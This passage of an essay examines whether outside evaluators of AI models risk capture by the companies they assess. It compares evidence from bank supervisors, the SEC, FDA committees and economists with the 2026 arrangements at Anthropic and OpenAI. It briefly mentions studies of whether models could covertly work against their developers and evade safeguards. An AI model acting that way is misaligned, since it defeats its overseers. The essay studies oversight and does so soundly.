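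Publicity should work against capture. AI evaluators publish their reasoning under their own names and critics read it, whereas critics don't read a doctor's prescriptions for nebivolol. Publicity protects less when the company redacts the evidence behind a conclusion. Controlling the evidence also gives the company influence over evaluators. A doctor can read about a drug in a journal that its maker doesn't own, but an AI evaluator often can't get the evidence anywhere else, and so has a reason the doctor lacks to stay on good terms with the company.

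Most of these differences make capture harder to see, and several should make it stronger. Finding out whether it is stronger requires evidence from people whose work is closer to an overseer's.

### Supervisors who work inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises some of the country's largest banks. In 1997 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, how to improve its examinations. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), Beim recommended that examiners spend more time learning about the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously, instead of relying on a single year-end examination as they had until then. Beim (2014) told the US Senate he believed this advice had significantly changed how examiners worked.

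Beim returned in 2009, after the financial crisis, at the request of the New York Fed's president. His team could ask anyone any question and had no reason to soften its report, because everyone expected it to stay internal. The team described a culture of groupthink and excessive deference to banks. CU Times (2014) quotes one supervisor in the report who had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job".

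This testimony is unusually frank, but the people giving it were looking back on a disaster, and Beim had no comparison group of supervisors who kept their distance from the banks. Some of those he interviewed also gave another explanation, that the relationship managers, who dealt with each bank, lacked seniority, training, experience and confidence. An examiner who defers to a senior banker out of uncertainty hasn't necessarily adopted the banker's outlook. Better training might correct that kind of deference, but it would do little for an examiner who sincerely saw things as the bank did.

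Carmen Segarra worked for the New York Fed when it had offices inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and secretly recorded meetings she attended. She later claimed in a lawsuit that the Fed had fired her for following Beim's recommendations, which it had not followed itself. ProPublica and the broadcaster NPR argued that her recordings supported the criticism of the New York Fed. Recordings are better evidence of how supervisors behaved than memories are, but these came from one employee in a dispute with her employer. They also can't show whether supervisors based outside Goldman would have been tougher.

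The Fed also worried about the outlook of people it hired from banks. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) noted that the New York supervision group was growing by 18.2 per cent. It said that many recruits brought valuable industry experience but could take time to develop a supervisory perspective, and that a number of their managers had no supervisory background either. People who learn how a trading desk hides its losses by working at a bank may also learn to see things from the desk's point of view.

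The closeness Beim recommended in 1997, for good reasons, resembles the access that embedded AI evaluators now have. The deference he found twelve years later suggests that supervisors can gain access without gaining the confidence to use it. It doesn't prove that closeness was a mistake, since distant examiners might have understood even less.

### Regulators who want jobs in the industry

A regulator who hopes to work for a bank might go easy on banks, or might be stricter, because banks will pay more for someone who knows demanding rules well. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call these possibilities "quid pro quo" and "regulatory schooling". They collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators, and compared movements between regulators and the private sector with the number of severe enforcement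 actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year.

Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for industry when enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned their new jobs by being lenient. They cite similar work by Agarwal and others, which found that state agencies that gave banks harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector.

Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". It can't show whether the people who left were the stricter or the more accommodating regulators. Heavy enforcement also gives banks a reason to hire anyone who understands the regulator, whatever that person did in office.

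deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, could link conduct to individuals. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Some of the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. As IR Magazine reports, those lawyers' cases recovered a larger share of losses as damages, more often involved criminal proceedings and more often named the chief executive as a defendant. The researchers also found some evidence of softer conduct, but the overall pattern was the reverse of what simple capture predicts.

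This finding may not carry over well to AI. A defence law firm gains from hiring a formidable opponent because the firm itself was never the target, whereas an AI company that hires one of its evaluators is hiring someone who has been judging it. The bank regulators in the CV study are more like AI evaluators in this respect, though that study is a looser test.

The SEC study also covers only cases that reached litigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that former SEC employees were in contact with current ones long before that stage. If those contacts ever persuaded the SEC to drop a case, that case would not appear in the data.

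Some evidence fits the usual suspicion that regulators favour an industry in the hope of working in it. A 1986 study by Cohen, cited by Lucca and colleagues, found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who went on to work in the industry had shifted their votes towards it in their final year of service. Such a shift is harder to explain by long-held opinions than a difference between commissioners would be, although a commissioner might also come to favour the industry for honest reasons and then join it.

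Investors seem to value former regulators. According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, which studied executives hired between 2001 and 2015, a financial firm's shares rose by about 0.6 per cent relative to its industry on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator. Shareholders would welcome expertise as well as influence, so the rise could reflect either or both. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) conclude that research hasn't settled whether the revolving door has weakened the SEC's enforcement.

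Contact may shift overseers' judgement in parts of their work where nobody counts the results. According to an article in ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who are hostile to private class actions, and hardly ever with the lawyers who bring them. They might come to share that hostility and use their discretion to undercut private suits, even while they win large damages in their own cases. This hypothesis about cultural capture has no data behind it yet, but it shows how an overseer could be captured in less visible parts of the job while still being tough in the visible part.

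An AI evaluator's hope of a job at a company is a weaker sign of leniency than it appears, because the evaluator might try to impress the company by finding a flaw that everyone else missed.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough. Their work is much closer to AI oversight than prescribing is, because they judge a company's product on evidence that is often ambiguous. Members with ties to drug companies also judge the same case, from the same presentations, as members without them. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, the FDA usually followed its advisers, and when they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval.

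In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The table converts her odds ratios into votes using an invented baseline, in which members without financial ties support the sponsor (the company seeking approval) 60% of the time. The intervals are approximate, calculated from her p-values.

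| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | Approximate 95% interval | Pro-sponsor votes per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | – | 60 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 64 |
| Sponsor only, any kind | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 69 |
| Sponsor only, advisory board | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 88 |

The kind of financial tie evidently matters. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) also found that members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it, and had no ties to its competitors, tended to vote more favourably. Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

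The intervals for exclusive ties (1.49) and shared ties (1.16) overlap a great deal, and the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that ties to rivals cancel out. Among oncologists, payments from rival companies did not seem to cancel out. The advisory-board figure is larger, but its interval is wide, so the true effect could be modest.

Companies may well choose advisers who already think highly of their drugs. A company's adviser may also know its drug better than the rest of the committee does. Pham-Kanter's data can't separate these explanations from a change of judgement. Two earlier studies, including one commissioned by the FDA, had found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. Her data set was far larger, so it deserves more weight, but an effect that smaller studies miss is probably not enormous.

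A biased vote need not change a decision. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports research which concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on voting outcomes. Arithmetic makes this plausible. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13 per cent of those present had a conflict, or about two people on a committee of 15. If each became 9 percentage points more likely to support the sponsor, as in the table, the two would add less than a fifth of a vote between them, and colleagues without conflicts would outvote them. A team of AI evaluators who all know people at the same company has no majority without ties to offset any bias.

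Drug advisory committees also hear from people who do not vote. Hayes and Prasad (2018), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, looked at everyone who speaks to the committee on cancer drugs. Its voting members had rarely declared a conflict since reforms in 2007. But of the physicians whom companies invited to speak over five years, 92 per cent had significant financial ties to a drug company, with a median payment of $35,000, and 47.4 per cent had documented payments from the company whose drug was under review. Of 103 speakers from the public, 31 reported ties to the company seeking approval.

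Researchers have studied how ties affect judgement only among the voting members, so nobody knows how much the speakers' ties altered what they said. The committee is in danger either way, because a member with no ties may still hear mostly from people who have them. Hayes and Prasad also think judgements about cancer drugs are unusually open to bias, because companies often test the drugs without a control group or measure something other than survival or quality of life. The evidence used to judge AI risk is at least as ambiguous.

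Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) similarly complain in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has policies to curb conflicts among the scientific members of its advisory committees, but has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives, who may belong to groups that drug companies fund. Hayes and Prasad cite a count in which 61 of 315 such representatives had conflicts. An organisation that screens its experts for direct payments can easily miss indirect ties through groups that companies fund.

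### Economists who depend on the people they study

Economists often explain how regulators become captured. Zingales argues that the same forces act on his own profession, because economists also need data, attention and outside work from the people they study.

Zingales had some evidence from a panel of prominent economists at American research universities. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the rest to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than they contribute to the firm. They reported no more confidence in their answers than the others did, which is slight evidence against the explanation that they knew more. Zingales also sorted 150 widely downloaded papers on executive pay by their conclusions and found that leading economics journals favoured those that justified high pay. However, he did the sorting himself, knowing what he expected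 to find, so his own bias may have affected the result.

Companies may invite economists onto boards because of opinions the economists already hold. Zingales replies that an economist wouldn't excuse a regulator on those grounds, because industry-friendly views would still help a career. But the difference between changing people's views and choosing people for their views matters more to the question of capture than he allows. A company that can choose its overseers gets lenient verdicts by picking people who already agree with it, without influencing anyone. Those people would find no change if they examined their own views, just as an economist who has always thought executives deserve their pay would find none.

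*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) makes a more careful comparison. In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money to buy bonds, hoping to raise output and inflation. Central banks employ many of the economists who study whether it works. The paper compares central-bank and university research on QE, using 54 studies by 116 economists. Every central-bank study found a statistically significant effect on output, while only half of the academic studies did. On average, the studies found that bond purchases worth 1 per cent of national income raised output by 0.24 per cent at the peak. The estimated effect was about 0.15 percentage points higher in studies written entirely by central bankers than in those with no central-bank author.

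Career incentives are one possible explanation for the gap. Central bankers whose estimates of QE's effect on output were one standard deviation larger later rose about half a rank further, where a full rank is a step such as economist to senior economist. Researchers at Germany's central bank, whose leaders opposed QE, tended to find smaller effects than academics did, though this result was statistically weak. Fabo and colleagues also surveyed 24 central banks and found that managers always reviewed research before its release at 38 per cent of them, and often did at another 21 per cent. Researchers whose managers review their work can tilt a paper to please them without coming to believe it, so the gap may reflect caution more than cognitive capture.

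However, central bankers were no more optimistic about their own bank's programme than about other banks' programmes. If they were only protecting their employer, we would expect them to favour their own bank's programme, whereas a shared faith in the tools of central banking would make them optimistic about QE everywhere. The test was weak because few papers studied more than one programme. Fabo and colleagues also acknowledge that people who believe in policy may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities.

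The size of the gap is also disputed. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap of 0.15 percentage points shrank to 0.04 with one method and to nothing with another, and most of the differences in effect size were no longer statistically significant. The more positive language in central-bank papers and the link with careers remained. Both had worked at the Bank of England and had papers in the sample, so readers may suspect bias, but anyone can repeat their calculations.

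Fabo and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme estimates should be given full weight because they came from respectable papers. Other researchers had cited two of these papers 741 and 316 times, and central bankers had used several of them in speeches. Fabo and colleagues also showed that central-bank papers reported larger effects at every point in the range, although most of those differences were not significant either.

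Each side is right about a different question. The typical central-bank economist may differ little from an academic, so it would be unfair to assume that a particular one has shifted. But the public hears most about the papers that report the largest effects, and those came disproportionately from central banks. The same could happen with AI evaluations if a few very reassuring reports attracted most attention.

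Economists most resemble AI evaluators in relying on companies for access to data. Zingales describes how a payday-loan company offered a younger colleague a field study because she had already written favourably about such loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result would have put future studies at risk. The energy company Enron disliked a teaching case that the Harvard professor Louis Wells had written from public sources. After an administrator passed on the complaint, Wells withdrew it and used a shortened version of a colleague's case, written with Enron's cooperation. He thought the replacement was more informative, and it probably was.

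Economists distrust this sort of dependence. Barrios and colleagues asked economists and members of the public how much they trusted a research finding, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 37 per cent if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee, and by only 44 per cent if the fee was $1 million. It fell by 52 per cent if a company had supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper. If the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12 per cent.

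These figures measure suspicion, which may be too high or too low. The respondents also seemed more lenient toward their own specialty. Economists who study competition between firms were less troubled than financial economists by an expert witness writing on antitrust, but more troubled by a financial consultant writing on trading. This looks like a field-wide bias blind spot, and it suggests that an AI evaluator's closest colleagues may not be the best judges of the evaluator's independence.

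### Which ties carry the lesson over

The evidence supports the fourth premise only in a weaker form than the argument from medicine requires. Professionals whose work resembles oversight sometimes judge in line with their ties, and expertise does not prevent it. But none of the researchers could assign ties at random, as economists did with the arrangements for paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It is therefore unclear how much of the pattern comes from changed judgement and how much from companies and institutions choosing people who already agreed with them.

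The lesson applies best to overseers who have a paid role with only the company under review, such as a seat on its advisory board. The evidence on central banks raises a similar concern about direct employment, particularly where managers see the work before the public does. An overseer with either tie should expect some risk of leniency, even if they don't feel lenient. The evidence on ties to several competing companies is mixed, and it is unclear whether the hope of a future job makes overseers more or less lenient.

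There is a convincing explanation of how dependence on a company for access could lead to capture, and there are some telling cases, but there is no good estimate of the size of the effect. The evidence on friendship and daily contact comes mainly from what bank supervisors told Beim. These three ties matter most for evaluators who take no money from AI companies. For those evaluators, the research on doctors and these other professions justifies suspicion and further measurement, but it doesn't support a number such as the 60 per cent chance of capture used earlier as an illustration.

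## The outside evaluators of AI models

In the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators began working inside the AI companies they assess, where they have more opportunity to see employees daily, befriend them and come to depend on the company for access.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check each company's safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, Amodei named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to giving this access immediately. On 12 September Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The companies also made a looser promise to the government.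 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The employee-like access that Anthropic announced in mid-October is meant to go further. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

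OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would catch them. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for unintended behaviour, and sets its own priorities within that run. The other two are Transluce, which has published an evaluation of how AI models behave in conversations about mental health, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

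Goodfire will publish some findings, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He considers all four assessors good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because assessors get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, depending on what each assessment needs.

### Who may redact what

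Companies often have good reasons to hold back what evaluators learn, since some details could help an attacker or a competitor. The right to redact is also their most direct influence over what the public reads. The terms differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may reveal about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, spring 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions |
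| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used the right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

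In September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than a hundred signatories. The letter calls for redactions to be temporary and limited to protecting critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. That is stricter than any arrangement in the table, but it would probably still have let Anthropic remove, at least temporarily, the evidence that it said could help other developers, because a company can describe almost anything important about its research as intellectual property.

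Apollo has an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or gossip, but readers might learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

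An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by judging whether they are appropriate. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see exactly what readers would miss (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on private evidence, including an internal survey, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

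### Tokens and donors

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it tokens. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR needs tokens to test a company's own model, just as a crash laboratory needs a car. The tokens its engineers use in their daily work are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

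METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It could probably afford to buy many tokens itself, so a threat to cut off its free ones would be unlikely to ruin it. Cheap lunches from drug companies seem to change what doctors prescribe without any threat, but those gifts go to the doctors personally. It is unclear whether a gift to an employer affects its staff in the same way.

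Critics worry more about donors. In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires investing in AI companies while also funding charities that set up evaluation organisations, with staff moving freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. SE Gyges traces some of METR's money along a similar route to Anthropic investors.

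METR says it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. This doesn't contradict the critics' charge, because the rule as METR states it covers employees but not investors. Its website lists more than a dozen sources of money, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. The website doesn't give the amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on any one of them.

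A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain if the company did well, but that interest could affect a finding only if METR's staff knew or guessed what the donor wanted. Donors who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming results. The donations are a reason to ask for fuller disclosure, but without evidence about a particular donor, they are weak evidence that METR is lenient towards a particular company.

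Goodfire's ties are more direct. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that Goodfire, which has assessed OpenAI, received an investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman also acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could judge OpenAI too harshly to please Anthropic, or too leniently in the hope of another offer. Refusing so much money is some evidence that Goodfire values working independently.

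### Former employees and job talks

Several evaluators used to work for companies they now assess. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, whose website lists him among its technical staff, and he worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic employee also left to join METR. Bak-Coleman gives a third example, Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that AI might manipulate people and later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the safety document for that model.

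Hewitt's case involves more than loyalty to a former client, because an evaluator who helped a company examine a model has a personal reason to think the company examined it properly. That reason applies only if the two pieces of work overlap, and persuasion and mental health overlap only partly.

People at AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. The Federal Reserve had a similar reason for hiring from banks. Somebody who has trained models at OpenAI will know where problems tend to go unnoticed. But if they left on bad terms, they might be too harsh.

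A job offer is harder to defend because evaluators don't need one to have expertise. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the people who worked on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. On the disclosure form, METR accurately answered "No" to the question about employment, since the person did not yet work at Anthropic. METR did not conceal the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. The form is at fault because it has no specific question about job offers.

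Research on other regulators does not settle whether the talks would have made this evaluator more lenient, but anyone negotiating with the company under review has an obvious reason to avoid offending it. Taking that person off the assessment would be a simple precaution, and would cause little disruption if the rest of the team could do the work.

### Friends, families and a shared office

In its disclosure of "strong social ties", as quoted by SE Gyges, METR also says that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Even evaluators who don't work inside these companies may therefore see their staff at lunch. The valuation experiments used short chats, so they can't show the effects of sharing a workplace for a year.

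METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

The reply answers the charge that the investigator was judging a company while their spouse helped run its foundation. It doesn't address whether the appointment was already under discussion, and Curi doesn't report that it was. The case also shows how a disclosure can go out of date, since the tie readers see now did not exist in that form when the investigators did their work.

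### The next invitation

Outside evaluators can examine the leading companies' models before release only if the companies give them access. METR lists fifteen reports on its model evaluations. It wrote twelve of them in partnership with the developer, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other three, written without any company involvement, were about Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

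Anyone can download those Chinese models, but the most important questions about OpenAI and Anthropic concern systems that outsiders can't download. An evaluator that offends a company may therefore lose access to the models it studies as well as a client. SE Gyges's main argument against METR is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which is an accurate description of a voluntary arrangement. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, similarly told Curi that the companies' safety efforts in general rest only on "their goodwill".

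Ending the arrangement would also hurt the companies. Anthropic promised this access publicly, and removing METR after a critical report would look like an admission. A widely publicised pledge therefore makes the threat of ending access weaker than it was when evaluators came and went quietly. A company could still respond more subtly, by answering questions slowly, narrowing the next assessment or choosing a different evaluator next year.

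The signatories of the forum's letter want companies to shield evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. They mention funding that would survive a dispute and protection from lawsuits, but not a right to return. Several of them lead or work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Transluce, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. That doesn't make the terms wrong, and many others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed as academics.

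### How evaluators test their own independence

Under METR's conflict of interest policy, staff judge potential conflicts by how an outsider would see them, rather than by how independent they feel. They write down the full details of each potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

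The test improves on asking evaluators whether they feel biased because it directs their attention to facts that others could check. But METR's staff still have to imagine the outsider's answer. If most of their friends work in AI safety, a friendship with someone at Anthropic may seem more ordinary to them than it would to a stranger. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" that reviews the oil companies BP and Shell and is funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and expects readers to find the evaluator's claim to independence hard to believe.

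The comparison is a good criticism of the donors' investments but a weaker one of METR's direct funding, since METR takes no money from the companies. It also concerns appearance more than fact, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges in writing that public perception matters as well as actual influence. An evaluator could fail METR's test while judging fairly, or pass it because nobody has noticed an important tie.

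In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a finding roughly halved when a company supplied the data and had a right of review. Embedded evaluators rely on company data and accept company redactions, so a reasonable reader would probably trust their assessments substantially less than assessments made without those conditions. For unreleased models, no assessments without those conditions exist. It may be more useful to compare embedded evaluators' assessments with the company's own report alone, since even a partly redacted outside review can improve on that.

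The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to evaluations more generally. The company under evaluation must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest and state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Bak-Coleman invents a case to show what the checklist would miss. A man helps found an AI company that he hopes his father will fund, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a negative review would mean no more invitations, so he writes a positive one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would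 reveal any of these conflicts.

An honest evaluator would still have to disclose most of these ties under AEF-1's general requirement. Specific questions matter because people forget ties that a form doesn't mention, or persuade themselves that they are irrelevant. Other fields have closed several of the gaps. The journal *PNAS* asks about interests from the previous 48 months, which would cover recent jobs and consulting. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to a company whose product competes with the one being considered. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and suggests that its drafters did not draw on the older experience of other fields.

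Disclosing past jobs and competitors' stakes would be easy to add to AEF-1. But disclosing dependence on future access wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart, because nearly every evaluator who works with these companies has this dependence.

Anthropic's definition of independence is also open to interpretation. Under it, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no pay from Anthropic, but its embedded team uses the company's equipment, offices and data. If "operationally" covers these, no evaluator working inside a company can fully meet the standard.

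### What METR disclosed in May 2026

METR has described its own dependence on the companies it evaluates. The *Frontier Risk Report* came from a pilot in which METR assessed several companies at once. None of them had a right to approve the published report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. It also acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

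Any participant could leave silently at any point before approving the release of its private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. A company that expected to do badly would have the strongest reason to leave, so the published results could make the industry look better than it is, even if METR assessed every remaining company perfectly.

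METR also says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit for this reason and had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its claims and conclusions.

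This is evidence that a tie affected what an evaluator did, and that the evaluator noticed. It does not contradict the claim that people rarely notice capture, because METR's staff were describing deliberate choices. They accepted weaker terms because they wanted companies to take part and saw that stricter terms might drive companies away. A person can remember and report a trade-off like that, just as a doctor can remember accepting a lunch, but would have no such memory of a gradual change in what arguments they found convincing.

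An evaluator who knowingly kept softening reports to keep access would be captured even if they privately remained sceptical, because the definition used here covers an overseer's actions as well as their beliefs. One pilot is too little evidence to show a lasting shift. OpenAI's later terms with Apollo are better in one respect because Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions, whereas METR mentioned only redactions it judged highly relevant.

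Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend and barely relevant is good editing. But METR lists it among the effects of its relationships, which suggests that it might have treated the same claim differently if it had not needed the company's goodwill. If unflattering claims had to be "solidly defensible" and flattering ones only plausible, the report would lean towards the companies even if every sentence in it was true.

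METR's staff also had to decide which redactions were important enough to mention, which they call "a subjective judgment call". They admit that companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and that the report doesn't mention some of these removals. The staff who judged the accommodations harmless also needed their relationships with the companies, so an unnoticed bias could have affected how they judged the effects of the bias they had noticed.

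METR nevertheless deserves credit for publishing all this. An evaluator that made the same concessions without disclosing them would look more independent. Evaluators will disclose less if critics punish them for every admission.

### Critics who disagree about the direction

SE Gyges objects that METR, as a check on Anthropic, isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no lasting authority. The facts support the last two objections. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who assess several of the world's largest companies, and the eleven-week study at Anthropic amounted to roughly half a year's work by one person. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but governments give those supervisors legal powers, and the New York Fed's examiners deferred to banks anyway.

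SE Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check rests on its small size and weak authority, not on capture, and would hold even if METR's judgement were perfect. Those limits might still make capture more likely, since a team that can't compel answers has to stay on good terms with the people who give them.

*METR DFIR Role*, by flyingpenguin, goes further and argues that embedding investigators in a company is itself the conflict of interest. It says that in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the period under investigation, assembled the data, supplied the credits, hosted the investigators and held redaction rights. For the first two visits, METR had 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion.

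If that account is right, the danger during those visits was information capture, because even a hostile investigator would have seen only what OpenAI's search had found. But the same critic says the full set arrived on the third visit, when METR could have checked whether the selection was misleading, which would have been much harder from outside the company. Giving investigators the complete records first and letting them choose their own samples would be a better remedy than staying away.

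Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and gives high priority to preventing AI catastrophes. Curi reports that people have singled out METR staff for ties to the movement and to the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies.

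If METR's staff share the movement's fear of a catastrophe, they could be too harsh on AI companies, or too trusting of people at Anthropic who share that fear. Bak-Coleman thinks warnings of human extinction are crankish, and distrusts the same funding network because it invests in AI companies.

METR's published conclusions don't fit neatly with a bias towards either alarm or Anthropic. In two reviews this year, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's current models is low, which an evaluator bent on alarm would be unlikely to keep doing. It also criticised both of the reports under review, which an evaluator that simply served Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Both biases might be present and partly cancel out, but an observer could say that of any moderate conclusion.

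Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is still young, that nobody has settled methods for measuring the danger, and that companies rarely make safety claims clear enough for an outsider to verify. She considers it premature to speak of auditing and thinks the public should not have to rely on opaque judgement. If she is right, evaluators should publish more of the evidence whoever they are, because even a perfectly independent team would be making judgements that readers can't check.

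### How much an adverse finding proves

METR's defenders can point to the review it published in May, in which it criticised the internal survey Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

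Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. An evaluator that wanted to spare the company embarrassment could have published only the updated review.

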